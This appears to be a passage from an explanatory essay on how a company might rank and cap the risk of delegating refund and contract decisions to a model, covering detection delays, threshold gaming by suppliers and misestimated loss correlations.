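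Under this cap, refunds clearly come first, because each dollar of yearly benefit uses about $1 of the cap for refunds and $133 for contracts. The stakes ratings gave the same order for a different reason. This result depends on staff finding refund faults within a week, which might not happen if the fault were in a policy summary that the checkers also used.

Finally, the company would calculate the marginal contributions of the remaining classes and choose the best combination within its limit on bad-year losses. It would repeat this once or twice a year and whenever it changed models. Between updates, it would keep each class's charge fixed so that department heads could plan.

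A bar has its own problems. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and a supplier who prefers to deal with the model could split a $400,000 contract in two to stay under it. The company would have to add up related contracts before applying the bar, as banks do with loans to connected borrowers. No trial of the combined procedure has been published, so nobody knows whether it would choose better than an experienced manager with a list.

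The portfolio half also depends on a correlation that the company can't estimate well. In the example with separate causes, contracts offer more benefit for their risk than refunds do only if the latent correlation for refunds is above about 0.12. The five-year record described earlier gave estimates of 0.11 for that correlation, when the true figure was 0.20, and $1.7 million for the bad-year loss. A company that trusted those estimates would put refunds first. It would also conclude that all its refunds and contracts fitted easily within the $3 million limit, when their true bad-year loss was $4.9 million. The wrong order would matter little, since the company would delegate both classes anyway. Misjudging the total would be more serious, but the cap on exposure before detection would still limit the total because it doesn't use the correlation.
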